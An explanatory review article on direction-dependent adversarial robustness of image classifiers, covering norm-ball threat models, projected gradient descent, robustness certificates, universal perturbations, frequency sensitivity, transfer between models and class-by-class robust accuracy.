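# Direction-dependent robustness: non-uniform adversarial perturbations, anisotropic certificates and what robustness benchmarks measure

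## Adversarial perturbations, norm balls and robustness certificates

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a row of a table, and returns one label from a fixed list. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which the classifier keeps returning the same label when somebody deliberately makes a small change to the input. The subject is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces it back to attacks on spam filters in 2004 and to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. It grew into a large field after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a deep network could be made to misclassify images with changes that a person can hardly see.

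Whether a change of a given size flips a classifier's label can depend on the direction of the change, and some inputs are far easier to flip than others. The standard tests and guarantees mostly leave out these differences and allow changes of equal size in every direction around every input, which is easy to state and makes results easy to compare. Work on direction-dependent robustness examines what this simplification misses and develops attacks and guarantees that don't rely on it.

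### The decision boundary, and a small example

Most classifiers compute a score for each class and return the class with the highest score. With two classes, the sign of the difference between the scores determines the prediction. The inputs where this difference is zero form the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. This boundary is a line or a curve for inputs with two features, and a 999-dimensional surface for images with a thousand pixels. An adversarial perturbation is a change, small by some measure, that moves an input across the boundary.

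A linear classifier with two features is enough to show most of the geometry. Suppose that its weights are 4 and 1 and that its score at some input is 2. If the first feature changes by δ₁ and the second by δ₂, the score becomes

2 + 4δ₁ + δ₂,

and the label flips when this drops below zero. A unit of change in feature 1 counts four times as much as a unit in feature 2. The boundary is a straight line, and Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the formula for its nearest point: the shortest perturbation that reaches the line is the weight vector multiplied by minus the score and divided by the squared length of the weights. Here that is −2/17 times (4, 1), or about (−0.47, −0.12), and its length is 2/√17, about 0.485.

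Other routes are longer. A route at an angle θ to the shortest one reaches the boundary after a distance of 0.485/cos θ. Lowering feature 1 alone is 14 degrees off the shortest route and reaches the boundary after 0.5, which is 3% farther. Lowering feature 2 alone is 76 degrees off and takes 2, about four times as far. If feature 1 rises by one unit for every four that feature 2 falls, the two effects cancel, so the input moves parallel to the boundary and the label never changes. Raising both features moves the input further into its own class.

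### Threat models and norm balls

Robustness is only meaningful if the attacker is limited, since an unlimited attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and recommends assuming that the attacker knows everything about the model. Most of the mathematics concerns capabilities, and in that narrower sense a threat model is the set of changes the attacker may make to an input. The budget is the size of the largest change in the set. The threat model also determines which attacks would refute a claim of robustness. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to size 1.5, an attack of size 3 may be informative, but it does not refute the claim.

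The usual measure of a perturbation's size is a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one number, and most work uses one of three norms. A norm ball is the set of all perturbations whose norm is at most the budget ε, and it need not be round.

| Norm | Size of a change | Ball in two dimensions | Smallest size that reaches the boundary in the example | Where it gets there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
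| ℓ₁ | sum of the absolute changes to all features | a diamond with its corners on the axes | 0.5 | (−0.5, 0) |
| ℓ₂ | ordinary straight-line distance | a disc | 0.485 | (−0.47, −0.12) |
| ℓ∞ | the largest absolute change to any one feature | a square with sides parallel to the axes | 0.4 | (−0.4, −0.4) |

All three distances equal the score divided by the dual norm of the weights, a formula that *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives for any linear classifier. The dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ budget (5 in the example), the length of the weight vector for ℓ₂ (√17), and the largest absolute weight for ℓ₁ (4). An attacker with an ℓ₁ budget therefore uses all of it on feature 1, while an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can move both features to the limit, because changing one doesn't reduce how far the other can move.

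Only the disc is isotropic in the strict sense of reaching equally far in every direction. The corners of the square are √2 times as far from the centre as the midpoints of its sides, and with n features that factor becomes √n. Swapping any two features leaves all three balls unchanged, but it changes the classifier in the example.

There is a decent argument for limiting changes to every pixel equally in images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observe that digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not react when every pixel changes by less than that. Because all the pixels share a scale, it is natural to use one limit for all of them. The argument does not carry over to a table with columns for age and income, which have no common unit.

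Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that norm-bounded threat models are highly limited and match real threats imperfectly. They still defend them, arguing that a model that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. However, robustness within a norm ball is only weak evidence of robustness to attackers who do not stay within it.

### Searching for a perturbation, and training against the search

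A formula gives the best attack on a linear classifier, but for a neural network the attacker has to search. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the gradient of the loss. The loss measures how wrong the network's output is, and its gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each input feature increases. The attacker moves the input a short step in the direction that increases the loss. If the step leaves the allowed set, a projection returns the input to the nearest allowed point. The attacker repeats this many times, usually from several random starting points. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the usual step keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every feature moves by the same amount, and the projection clips each feature to within ε of its original value.

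Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced the one-step version, the fast gradient sign method, which is exact for a two-class linear classifier. In the running example, it lowers both features by ε, which reduces the score by 4ε through feature 1 and ε through feature 2, or 5ε in total. Invisible changes can be enough because their effects add up across features. With n features and weights of average size m, the score moves by εmn, so changing each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01 shifts the score by 1 if the average weight is 0.01.

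Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. At each step an attack such as PGD alters the current training examples, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to classify the altered versions correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min–max problem:

minimize over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y).

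Here θ is the network's parameters, L is the loss and S is the set of allowed changes. The formula does not require S to be a ball. Mądry and colleagues chose the ℓ∞ ball as a stand-in for changes that leave an image looking the same, and suggested richer notions of visual similarity for later research. Whatever the choice of S, PGD finds a bad perturbation but may not find the worst one. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that training therefore minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss and does not guarantee robustness.

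### Robust accuracy and certified accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. It depends on the attack as well as on the model. When a search fails, there may be nothing to find, or the search may have missed it, and the number alone cannot settle which. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) puts the limitation precisely: such a figure holds for the fixed set of attacks tried, and not for every attacker who stays within the norm bound. (Brau and colleagues use "robust accuracy" for the share that would survive every allowed change, a quantity that is usually out of reach.)

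A certificate is a proof that the prediction stays the same for every change in a stated region, not only for the changes an attack tries. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a certificate covers the whole budget. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) explains that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy against the worst possible attacker, and attack-measured accuracy is an upper bound. For example, if a model still classifies 60 of 100 test inputs correctly under an attack, and certificates cover 45 of those, its accuracy against the worst possible attacker is between 45% and 60%. The other 15 inputs are undecided.

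The simplest certificates use a bound on how fast the score can change. If the score never changes by more than L per unit of distance, a score of 2 cannot reach zero within a distance of 2/L. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant. For the linear classifier under ℓ₂, it is the length of the weight vector, √17, and the certificate 2/√17 is exactly the distance to the boundary. For deep networks, a quick estimate multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the separate layers, which typically makes L much too large and the certificate much too small. Even the exact L can give too small a certificate, because it is the steepest slope anywhere, in any direction, and the slope near the given input may be much lower.

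Other methods don't rely on a single slope. A complete verifier determines whether any allowed change flips the label. This problem is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so the computation required can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote, and its certificate applies to this voting classifier.

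Brau and colleagues caution that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. A confidently wrong model can have a valid certificate for its mistake, so certified accuracy also requires a correct label. They also caution that a model can be certifiable without being robust. For example, a linear classifier is trivial to certify, but its certified radii are tiny if its inputs lie close to the boundary.

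### Why a ball stops at the weakest direction

The directional margin is the distance from an input to the decision boundary along a given direction, and it is infinite if that direction never meets the boundary. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) defines the margin more generally, as the length of the smallest successful perturbation within a chosen subspace, such as a plane or a line through the input. A line extends both ways from the input, so its margin is the smaller of two directional margins.

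The radius of a valid ball certificate cannot exceed the smallest directional margin. In the example, a certified radius of 0.6 would be wrong because lowering feature 1 by 0.55 stays inside that ball and flips the label. For any classifier, if the margin along some direction is shorter than the certified radius, a point just past the boundary lies inside the ball but has a different label. The same argument applies to ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ balls if the margins are measured in the same norm as the ball.

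This ceiling comes from the shape of the region, so better proof techniques cannot raise it. The best possible ℓ₂ certificate for the example is 0.485, although feature 2 alone could fall by 1.9 without changing the label. *On Certifying Non-uniform Bound against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) addresses this by certifying a region with a separate limit for each feature, which can enclose a larger volume than any region with one limit for all features.

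The smallest margin of a real network is hard to find because there are infinitely many directions, and testing a thousand without changing the label proves nothing about the next one. PGD at a fixed budget shows only whether the attack succeeds within that budget. To estimate a distance, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace the network near the current point with its linear approximation, move to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeat until the label changes. On the linear example, one step is enough, apart from a small push to cross the line. On a curved boundary, the method may find a crossing that is not the closest, so its result is an upper bound on the true margin, whereas a certificate gives a lower bound.

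### Directions, inputs and attackers

Robustness can be uneven in three separate ways, and an argument about one of them often proves nothing about the others.

In the example, how far a single input can move before it crosses the decision boundary depends on the direction. The limit is 0.485 along the shortest route and 2 along feature 2, and there is no limit parallel to the boundary.

Margins also differ between inputs. If a second input has a score of 0.2, every finite margin is a tenth of what it was for the first input, 0.0485 along the shortest route and 0.2 along feature 2. With a linear classifier, the ratios between margins in different directions are the same at every input. A neural network's decision boundary bends, so the weak directions can differ from one input to the next. Averaging over inputs hides such differences. Carlini and colleagues list the mean smallest perturbation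 as one common measure of robustness, but two inputs with distances to the boundary of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same mean as two inputs at 0.5. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 succeeds on one input in the first pair and neither in the second.

Unevenness in what the attacker can or wants to do is not a property of the model, so measuring the network cannot reveal it. In malware detection, an example from Carlini and colleagues, the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, not the reverse error. The attacker need not keep the change small, but the altered program still has to do its damage. Vassilev and colleagues note that attacks on network traffic and program files must respect the rules of those formats, and that methods borrowed from images tend to produce files that could not exist. In the linear example, if the attacker cannot change feature 1, such as the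 age of an account, the distance that matters is 2, and a certified radius of 0.485 understates the safety of the input about fourfold. If the attacker can easily change feature 1 by 0.6, the same certificate is still valid but offers no protection against that change.

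## How the distance to the decision boundary changes with direction

In the linear example with two features, a random line through the input has an even chance of lying within 45 degrees of the shortest route, and so of reaching the boundary within 1.4 times the shortest distance. Photographs have thousands of features, so almost every direction runs nearly parallel to the boundary.

### Random directions

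Suppose the boundary near an input with d features is flat and at distance r, and let n be the unit vector that points straight at it. As in the two-feature example, the distance to the boundary along any other unit vector v is r divided by v·n, the cosine of the angle between v and n. The squares of v's d components add up to 1. If v is random, these squares all have the same average, so the squared component along n averages 1/d, and the component's typical size is 1/√d. The boundary is then about √d times as far away along v as it is along n.

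CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. With that many features, v·n closely follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, so half of its values lie within 0.674/√d of zero. If the attacker can move either way along each line, the median distance to the boundary is r√3,072/0.674, or about 82r. Half of the lines reach the boundary between 48r and 174r, and only about three in a hundred million reach it within 10r. If the attacker can move only one way, half of the directions never reach the boundary.

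This is why a network can tolerate heavy noise and still fail against an invisible attack. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and r is 0.2. The shortest perturbation, if spread evenly over the image, changes each value by 0.2/√3,072, or 0.0036, which is less than one step of an 8-bit image. Random noise of length 82r changes each value by about 0.3.

Higher resolution makes the attack even harder to see. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026), increasing the image size from 64 to 400 pixels a side on the VegSeed dataset cut the average (root-mean-square) change per pixel about fourfold. If the straight-line distance to the boundary, r, had stayed fixed, the change per pixel would have fallen about sixfold, so r rose somewhat.

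An attacker who can combine several random directions can change the label with a much smaller perturbation than one who has a single random direction. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) analysed an attacker who gets a random subspace of dimension m (a random plane through the input, if m is 2) and looks for the shortest label-changing perturbation inside it. If the boundary is flat, that perturbation lies along the projection of the boundary's unit normal n onto the subspace. The projection has a length of about √(m/d), where d is the input dimension, so the distance to the boundary within the subspace is about √(d/m) times r, the shortest distance in any direction. For a two-class linear classifier and m of at least 250, their bounds put the distance within about 15% of this value with a probability above 70%.

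The distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions the attacker can use, so a small fraction of them is enough to reduce it substantially. A random 1% of the dimensions, which is 31 of the 3,072 for CIFAR-10, brings the distance down to 10r.

The same law holds for curved boundaries if they are flat enough. Over a sideways distance s, a boundary with radius of curvature R departs from a flat one by about s²/2R. An attacker in a random subspace travels about √(d/m) times r, so the departure is about (d/m)r²/2R, which must be small compared with r. The theorem therefore requires R to be at least 5(d/m) times the distance to the boundary, multiplied by a constant that approaches 1 as m grows. The distance in the subspace then lies between roughly 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/m)r. For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, R must be at least 500 times the distance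 to the boundary, and for a single random direction on CIFAR-10, more than 15,000 times. The curvature condition applies separately to the boundary with each nearby class, and sharp corners where several boundaries meet do not violate it.

Fawzi and colleagues checked the law on four image networks, using 1,000 images for each network and subspaces that ranged from the whole space down to 1% of the dimensions. The average ratio of measured to predicted distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 for every network and subspace size. The ratio varied more between individual images, with a standard deviation of up to 0.34. Their table does not cover single random directions, where the theorem needs the flattest boundary and its constants are loosest. In a separate demonstration, they limited the perturbation to overlaid copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in different places and sizes, and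 could still change a label without visibly changing the picture.

### How many directions are dangerous

The shortest path to a flat boundary is unique, but a larger budget lets an attack cross the boundary in other directions too. If the boundary is at distance r along its unit normal n, an attack with budget ε succeeds in any direction whose component along n is at least r/ε. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) calculates how many of these directions can be mutually orthogonal. The squared components of n along k orthogonal unit vectors add up to at most 1. If each component is at least α, then kα² is at most 1, so k cannot exceed 1/α². Vectors arranged symmetrically around n, as the edges at the corner of a cube surround its diagonal, reach this limit, rounded down and capped at the input dimension d. With α = r/ε, the limit is (ε/r)²,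 giving one direction at a budget of r, four at 2r and a hundred at 10r.

To apply this to a neural network, they replace n with the direction of the loss gradient, and r with the increase in loss needed to change the label, divided by the length of the gradient. (The paper prints the ratio for α inverted, so according to its text the count falls as the budget grows.) The required increase isn't known in advance, so they try several values and keep the set with the most successful attacks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) gives a matching construction for ℓ∞ attacks, in which k orthogonal patterns of +1 and −1 each have 1/√k of the full agreement with the signed gradient.

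The first counts of orthogonal adversarial directions came from MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. At an ℓ₂ budget of 5, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 such directions for a fully connected network, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable digits. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second, deeper network. Random perturbations of length 5 from the space that these directions span fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%, so the adversarial inputs fill a region rather than being isolated points. For a pair of convolutional networks, the average was 15 directions, of which about two transferred.

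These counts depend heavily on the budget and the search method. For a closely related network, the same paper reports a mean distance of 1.64 in the adversarial direction. A flat boundary at that distance would allow only nine orthogonal directions at a budget of 5, so either the boundary bends towards the digits, or digits much closer to it than 1.64 raise the average count. On the fully connected network, two other search methods found 2.6 directions and 1 direction.

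Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, use a stricter search that finds the nearest boundary point, then the nearest one at right angles to that direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. If the boundary were a single flat surface, the search would end after the first step, because every direction at right angles to n runs parallel to it. They tested two ResNets, a widely used type of convolutional network, on 100 CIFAR-10 images. The distance rose smoothly through all 50 directions, with most of the increase in the first few, and directions sampled in between mostly met the boundary at similar distances. The ten classes give nine boundaries around each image, which could account for only nine of these directions. A certified ellipsoid around such an image would have to stay short along all 50. The measurements exclude boundary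 points with impossible pixel values, and for the standard network as few as 40% of the sampled directions remained, so the sampled distances may look somewhat shorter than they are.

They also measured the boundary's curvature, which Fawzi and colleagues had judged by eye from two-dimensional cuts. The boundary curves much more within the adversarial directions than within random subspaces. This explains how the √(d/m) law can fit so well even for networks whose boundaries are far from flat in the directions an attacker would use.

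### Directions that work on many images

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that the weak directions of different images overlap so much that one fixed pattern fools a network on most photographs. The algorithm goes through a set of training images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails on an image, it adds the smallest change that would make the pattern succeed, then shrinks the result to fit the budget. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale, such patterns changed the label of 78% to 94% of new images from ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes, on six networks. A pattern made for one of these networks, VGG-19, changed at least 53% of labels on each of the other five.

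To explain why a single perturbation can fool a network on most images, "Universal adversarial perturbations" computes the smallest perturbation that changes the network's label for each of many images. Each of these perturbations is normal to the decision boundary. The paper scales them to length 1 and stacks them as the columns of a matrix, whose singular values measure how strongly the columns concentrate along each of a series of orthogonal directions. The singular values fall off slowly for independent random columns, but they fell off quickly for a network called CaffeNet, so a small number of directions account for most of its boundary normals.

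A test on new images supports this reading. At an ℓ₂ norm of 2,000, a random vector changed 10% of labels, a random vector from the space of the top 100 singular directions changed 38%, and the optimized universal pattern changed 85%. The 38% is close to what flat boundaries would give. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that √d times the smallest perturbation is about 20,000 for most images, so the smallest perturbation has a norm of about 50. If every boundary's normal lay inside the 100-dimensional space, a random vector of length 2,000 from that space would cross about 40% of the boundaries. A random vector points away from a flat boundary half of the time, so it can't cross more than 50% on average. The optimized pattern exceeds that limit because the algorithm chooses its direction.

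Curvature also helps the attacker. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) finds that universal patterns point in directions where the boundary curves strongly towards the images, although the algorithm does not explicitly search for such directions. Paiton and colleagues report that the average curvature near adversarial points of standard networks tends to be negative, meaning that the boundary curves away from the image. The two findings are compatible because Paiton and colleagues found both signs of curvature at every boundary point, and an average over thousands of directions can be negative even when the boundary curves strongly towards the image in a few of them.

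A linear subspace may be too simple a description. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) used principal component analysis to fit one to gradients from 9,000 images, then used it to narrow an attack's search. This worked about as well as the basic attack, while a curved, low-dimensional description learned by a neural network clearly improved the attack. But the fitted subspace had about 9,000 dimensions, so the result is weak evidence about the top 100 directions.

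### Data and architecture

Measuring margins along random axes cannot reveal which directions are weak, because random subspaces of the same dimension tend to meet the boundary at similar distances. *Hold me tight!* (Ortiz-Jiménez et al.) shows this on artificial data with 100 features, where one direction separates the classes and all the others contain only noise. For a network trained on this data, the median margin was 2.5 along the informative direction and 102 in a three-dimensional subspace orthogonal to it. In a random three-dimensional subspace it was 28, because a random subspace is always slightly aligned with the informative direction.

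Nobody knows in advance which directions are informative for photographs, so the same team used spatial frequencies. The discrete cosine transform represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading (low frequency) to rapid alternation between neighbouring pixels (high frequency). The team restricted the DeepFool search to one band of frequencies at a time and recorded the margin in each. On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones, while on CIFAR-10 they were fairly even across the spectrum.

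They then swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet the margins swapped too, which shows that the pattern comes largely from the data. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed. This network was nearly insensitive to high frequencies, and its accuracy on normal images fell by only about three points. A network trained on normal images classified just 27% of the filtered ones correctly, so it had relied on fine detail that it did not need for good accuracy.

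Architecture matters too. For *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues created many two-class datasets that differ only in the frequency of the single wave pattern that separates the classes. A simple linear classifier does well on such data. Large convolutional networks fitted nearly all the training data each time, but for many frequencies they did poorly on new examples. Removing the pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values and keep only one in every few, largely eliminated the differences between frequencies. Pooling makes several frequencies indistinguishable, so noise from the others mixes with the informative one, and how much information survives depends on the frequency. Pooling also makes some frequencies slower to learn even when no information is lost.

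Neural anisotropy directions are orthogonal directions ranked by how readily an architecture separates data along them. Researchers can estimate them before training by giving the network random weights many times, computing the gradient of its output with respect to the input each time, and finding the directions in which these gradients vary most (the leading eigenvectors of their covariance matrix). Each architecture has its own set, and the order does not simply run from low to high frequencies.

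Two experiments on CIFAR-10 show that the ranking affects real training. In the first, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues planted a faint artificial clue to the label in every training image. A ResNet-18 learned the clue and did very badly on clean test images when the clue lay along the top-ranked directions, but its test accuracy was almost normal when the clue lay along the lowest-ranked ones. The second experiment reversed the order of the directions in all images, a rotation that removes no information. The networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly, but test accuracy fell sharply.

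*Hold me tight!* attributes the margins to the data, whereas *Neural Anisotropy Directions* gives the architecture a large role. The results are consistent if the dataset supplies the usable directions and the architecture determines which of them the network learns first. That would also explain why the margins after the frequency swap were not an exact mirror image of the originals. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) also concludes that the frequencies to which a model is sensitive depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) hypothesizes, with experimental support, that for some architectures training changes the network's sensitivity only within a small subspace. Neural anisotropy directions rank directions by how easily a network learns from them,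 so they cannot replace measuring margins after training.

### Adversarial training, and a disagreement about frequencies

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured sensitivity to each frequency in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They added a single wave pattern of fixed size to every test image, recorded the error rate, and repeated this for each frequency. They also examined the frequencies in successful PGD attacks.

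| Work | Quantity | Standard network | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, *Hold me tight!* | Shortest label-changing perturbation in a frequency band | MNIST and ImageNet: shortest at low frequencies. CIFAR-10: fairly even | Longer, with the largest increase at high frequencies |
| Yin and colleagues, wave patterns | Error rate after adding one wave of fixed size | High except at the lowest frequencies | CIFAR-10: lower at high frequencies, higher at the lowest |
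| Yin and colleagues, PGD attacks | Frequencies in successful perturbations | Spread evenly | Mostly low |

The two teams measured different things on ImageNet, which is why their results seem to conflict. In the first row, networks are least robust at low frequencies, while in the second they are most robust at the lowest ones. The first team searched within each frequency band for the worst perturbation to each image, whereas Yin and colleagues added fixed waves, chosen without regard to the image, and measured the average effect. A network can withstand most smooth changes and still be fooled by a few, and Yin and colleagues expected that a targeted search at low frequencies would easily find errors. Their ImageNet map also covers little more than the lowest quarter of the frequency range along each axis, so it leaves out most of the high frequencies where the first team found large margins.

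Both teams agree that adversarial training adds the most robustness at high frequencies, even though Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the perturbations used in adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lie almost entirely at low frequencies. Their explanation is that small shifts of the training images can make a feature useless to the network, which then stops depending on it and becomes insensitive along a whole set of other directions. The effect can be very local. When they replaced 100 of a trained ResNet-18's training images with adversarial versions and trained it a little further, the boundary moved much farther away from those images in the direction of the original attack, but moved far less around 1,000 unchanged images.

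Adversarial training improves robustness at high frequencies but can reduce it at low ones. In tests by Yin and colleagues, an adversarially trained network had more than twice the error rate of a standard one under noise confined to the very lowest frequencies. Adversarial training also cut accuracy on images with the most severe loss of contrast, a low-frequency change, from 86% to 55%. However, frequency content does not fully predict how training affects robustness. When they trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog, its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%.

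Paiton and colleagues confirm for CIFAR-10 that adversarial training moves the boundary away from the images, and find that it also flattens it. Across their models, the training method affected distances and curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. Distances also vary less between directions after adversarial training, so a ball describes the safe region around an input somewhat better than it does for a standard network. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports a related change on MNIST, where the singular values of the perturbation matrix fall off more slowly after adversarial training, which means that the weak directions of different images overlap less.

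### Do different models share their weak directions?

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found the gradients of different ImageNet models to be almost at right angles, yet universal perturbations transferred between such models. High dimensionality explains much of this apparent conflict. With 150,000 features, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.0026. If the boundary normals of two models were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.05, the first model's attack direction would reach a flat boundary of the second after 20r, where r is the shortest distance to that boundary, while a random direction would need about 390r.

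Tramèr and colleagues directly measured the gap between two networks' decision boundaries on MNIST. Along the adversarial direction, the first network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the input, and the second's differed by only 0.32. When the second network was adversarially trained, the difference grew to 0.63, still far too small to stop an attack of size 5.

More recent work finds that adversarially trained models share weak directions much more than standard ones do. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) measures how much adversarial sensitivity pairs of classifiers share. The measure is near zero for any pair that includes a standard model and consistently positive for pairs of robust models, even with different architectures. Between robust models, ordinary PGD transfers about as well as an attack designed for transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also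 finds, across a large collection of models, that attacks made on adversarially trained models transfer better than attacks made on standard ones, and best of all to other adversarially trained models.

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) found the same pattern in the directions themselves in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*. Across many networks, the most sensitive input directions overlapped very little between standard networks, more between robust ones, and only modestly across the two groups. Their models predict brain responses to images, not class labels, and all the robust ones are versions of ResNet-50, so a shared architecture may explain part of the agreement. Architecture seems to matter in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), where perturbations made for one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 transferred to other ResNet-18s but less well to vision transformers,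 which process an image as a sequence of patches.

When several robust models serve as backups for one another, an attacker who finds a weak direction of one has a fair chance of fooling the others.

Paiton and colleagues updated the measurements of boundary distances and curvature in 2026, but for ResNets on CIFAR-10. The frequency-band margins and neural anisotropy directions described above come from convolutional networks of 2020 or earlier, and *Neural Anisotropy Directions* leaves transformers to future work, so these results may not hold for current vision models. For models that combine images and text, *LAMP* (2026) describes the use of universal perturbations as still limited. Other work on these models examines the network's internal layers or representations instead of measuring distances to a boundary. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies sensitive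 directions in the intermediate layers, and *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tracks how far an image's internal representation moves when particular frequencies change. It finds that the representation can shift considerably while the answer stays the same, which a test based only on changed answers would miss.

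## How vulnerability differs between inputs and between classes

The drop in robust accuracy from one budget to the next is the share of test images whose smallest adversarial distance lies between the two. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, attacked ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD at several ℓ∞ budgets. Their accuracies imply these distributions:

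| Smallest successful change | Standard network | Network adversarially trained at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None needed (already misclassified) | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Up to 1/255 | 37.2% | 3.8% |
| 1/255 to 2/255 | 48.9% | 4.5% |
| 2/255 to 4/255 | 8.8% | 10.1% |
| 4/255 to 8/255 | 0.1% | 22.6% |
| More than 8/255 | 0% | 43.1% |

PGD can miss the nearest crossing, so some images are closer to the boundary than the table shows, but adversarial training clearly spreads the distances out. About 8% of the images still fail by 2/255, while 43% are classified correctly at 8/255. That 43% robust accuracy would be the same whether an image failed at 1/255 or at 7/255.

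The adversarially trained network loses between 4 and 6 percentage points of accuracy for each additional 1/255 of budget, from zero to 8/255. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives a reason for such steady losses at small budgets. An attack succeeds once it closes the gap between the network's two highest scores. Among gaps near zero, every size is about equally common, so any budget, however small, lets the attack succeed on some images, and doubling a small budget roughly doubles their number.

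Such measurements can use a verifier instead of an attack, which removes the doubt about missed crossings. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn study the critical ε, the largest budget at which the network is still provably robust on a given image. Earlier measurements on MNIST had looked roughly log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the critical ε values follow a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues find that most adversarially trained networks do not fit that shape, so a mean and a standard deviation are not enough to recover the distribution. Complete verification took a lot of compute for some of the larger networks, which limited the precision of the results.

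### Robust accuracy class by class

Some of the spread follows class lines. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained two networks on CIFAR-10, which has equally many images of each class, and attacked them with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Converted from their error rates, the accuracies in percent are:

| Class | Clean, standard ResNet-18 | Clean, adversarially trained ResNet-18 | Robust, adversarially trained ResNet-18 | Robust, adversarially trained WideResNet-28 |
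|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2 | 93.9 | 65.7 | 70.7 |
| Ship | 96.5 | 93.6 | 59.2 | 59.2 |
| Truck | 95.7 | 90.5 | 57.7 | 60.6 |
| Plane | 96.0 | 88.3 | 55.1 | 58.6 |
| Horse | 94.8 | 90.2 | 53.0 | 59.3 |
| Frog | 94.9 | 87.4 | 48.5 | 39.1 |
| Dog | 90.0 | 73.1 | 33.6 | 38.4 |
| Bird | 93.6 | 76.7 | 31.6 | 34.2 |
| Deer | 93.9 | 79.2 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Cat | 88.7 | 65.2 | 17.3 | 22.8 |

The ResNet-18's robust accuracy averages 45% across classes, but it is much higher for cars and much lower for cats. Poor clean accuracy explains only part of this gap. Of the images that the network classifies correctly without an attack, it still classifies 70% of the cars correctly under attack, but only 27% of the cats. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, robust accuracy ranges from 26% for the digit 8 to 61% for the digit 1. Randomized smoothing gives a similar ranking on CIFAR-10, so the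 gaps are not specific to PGD training.

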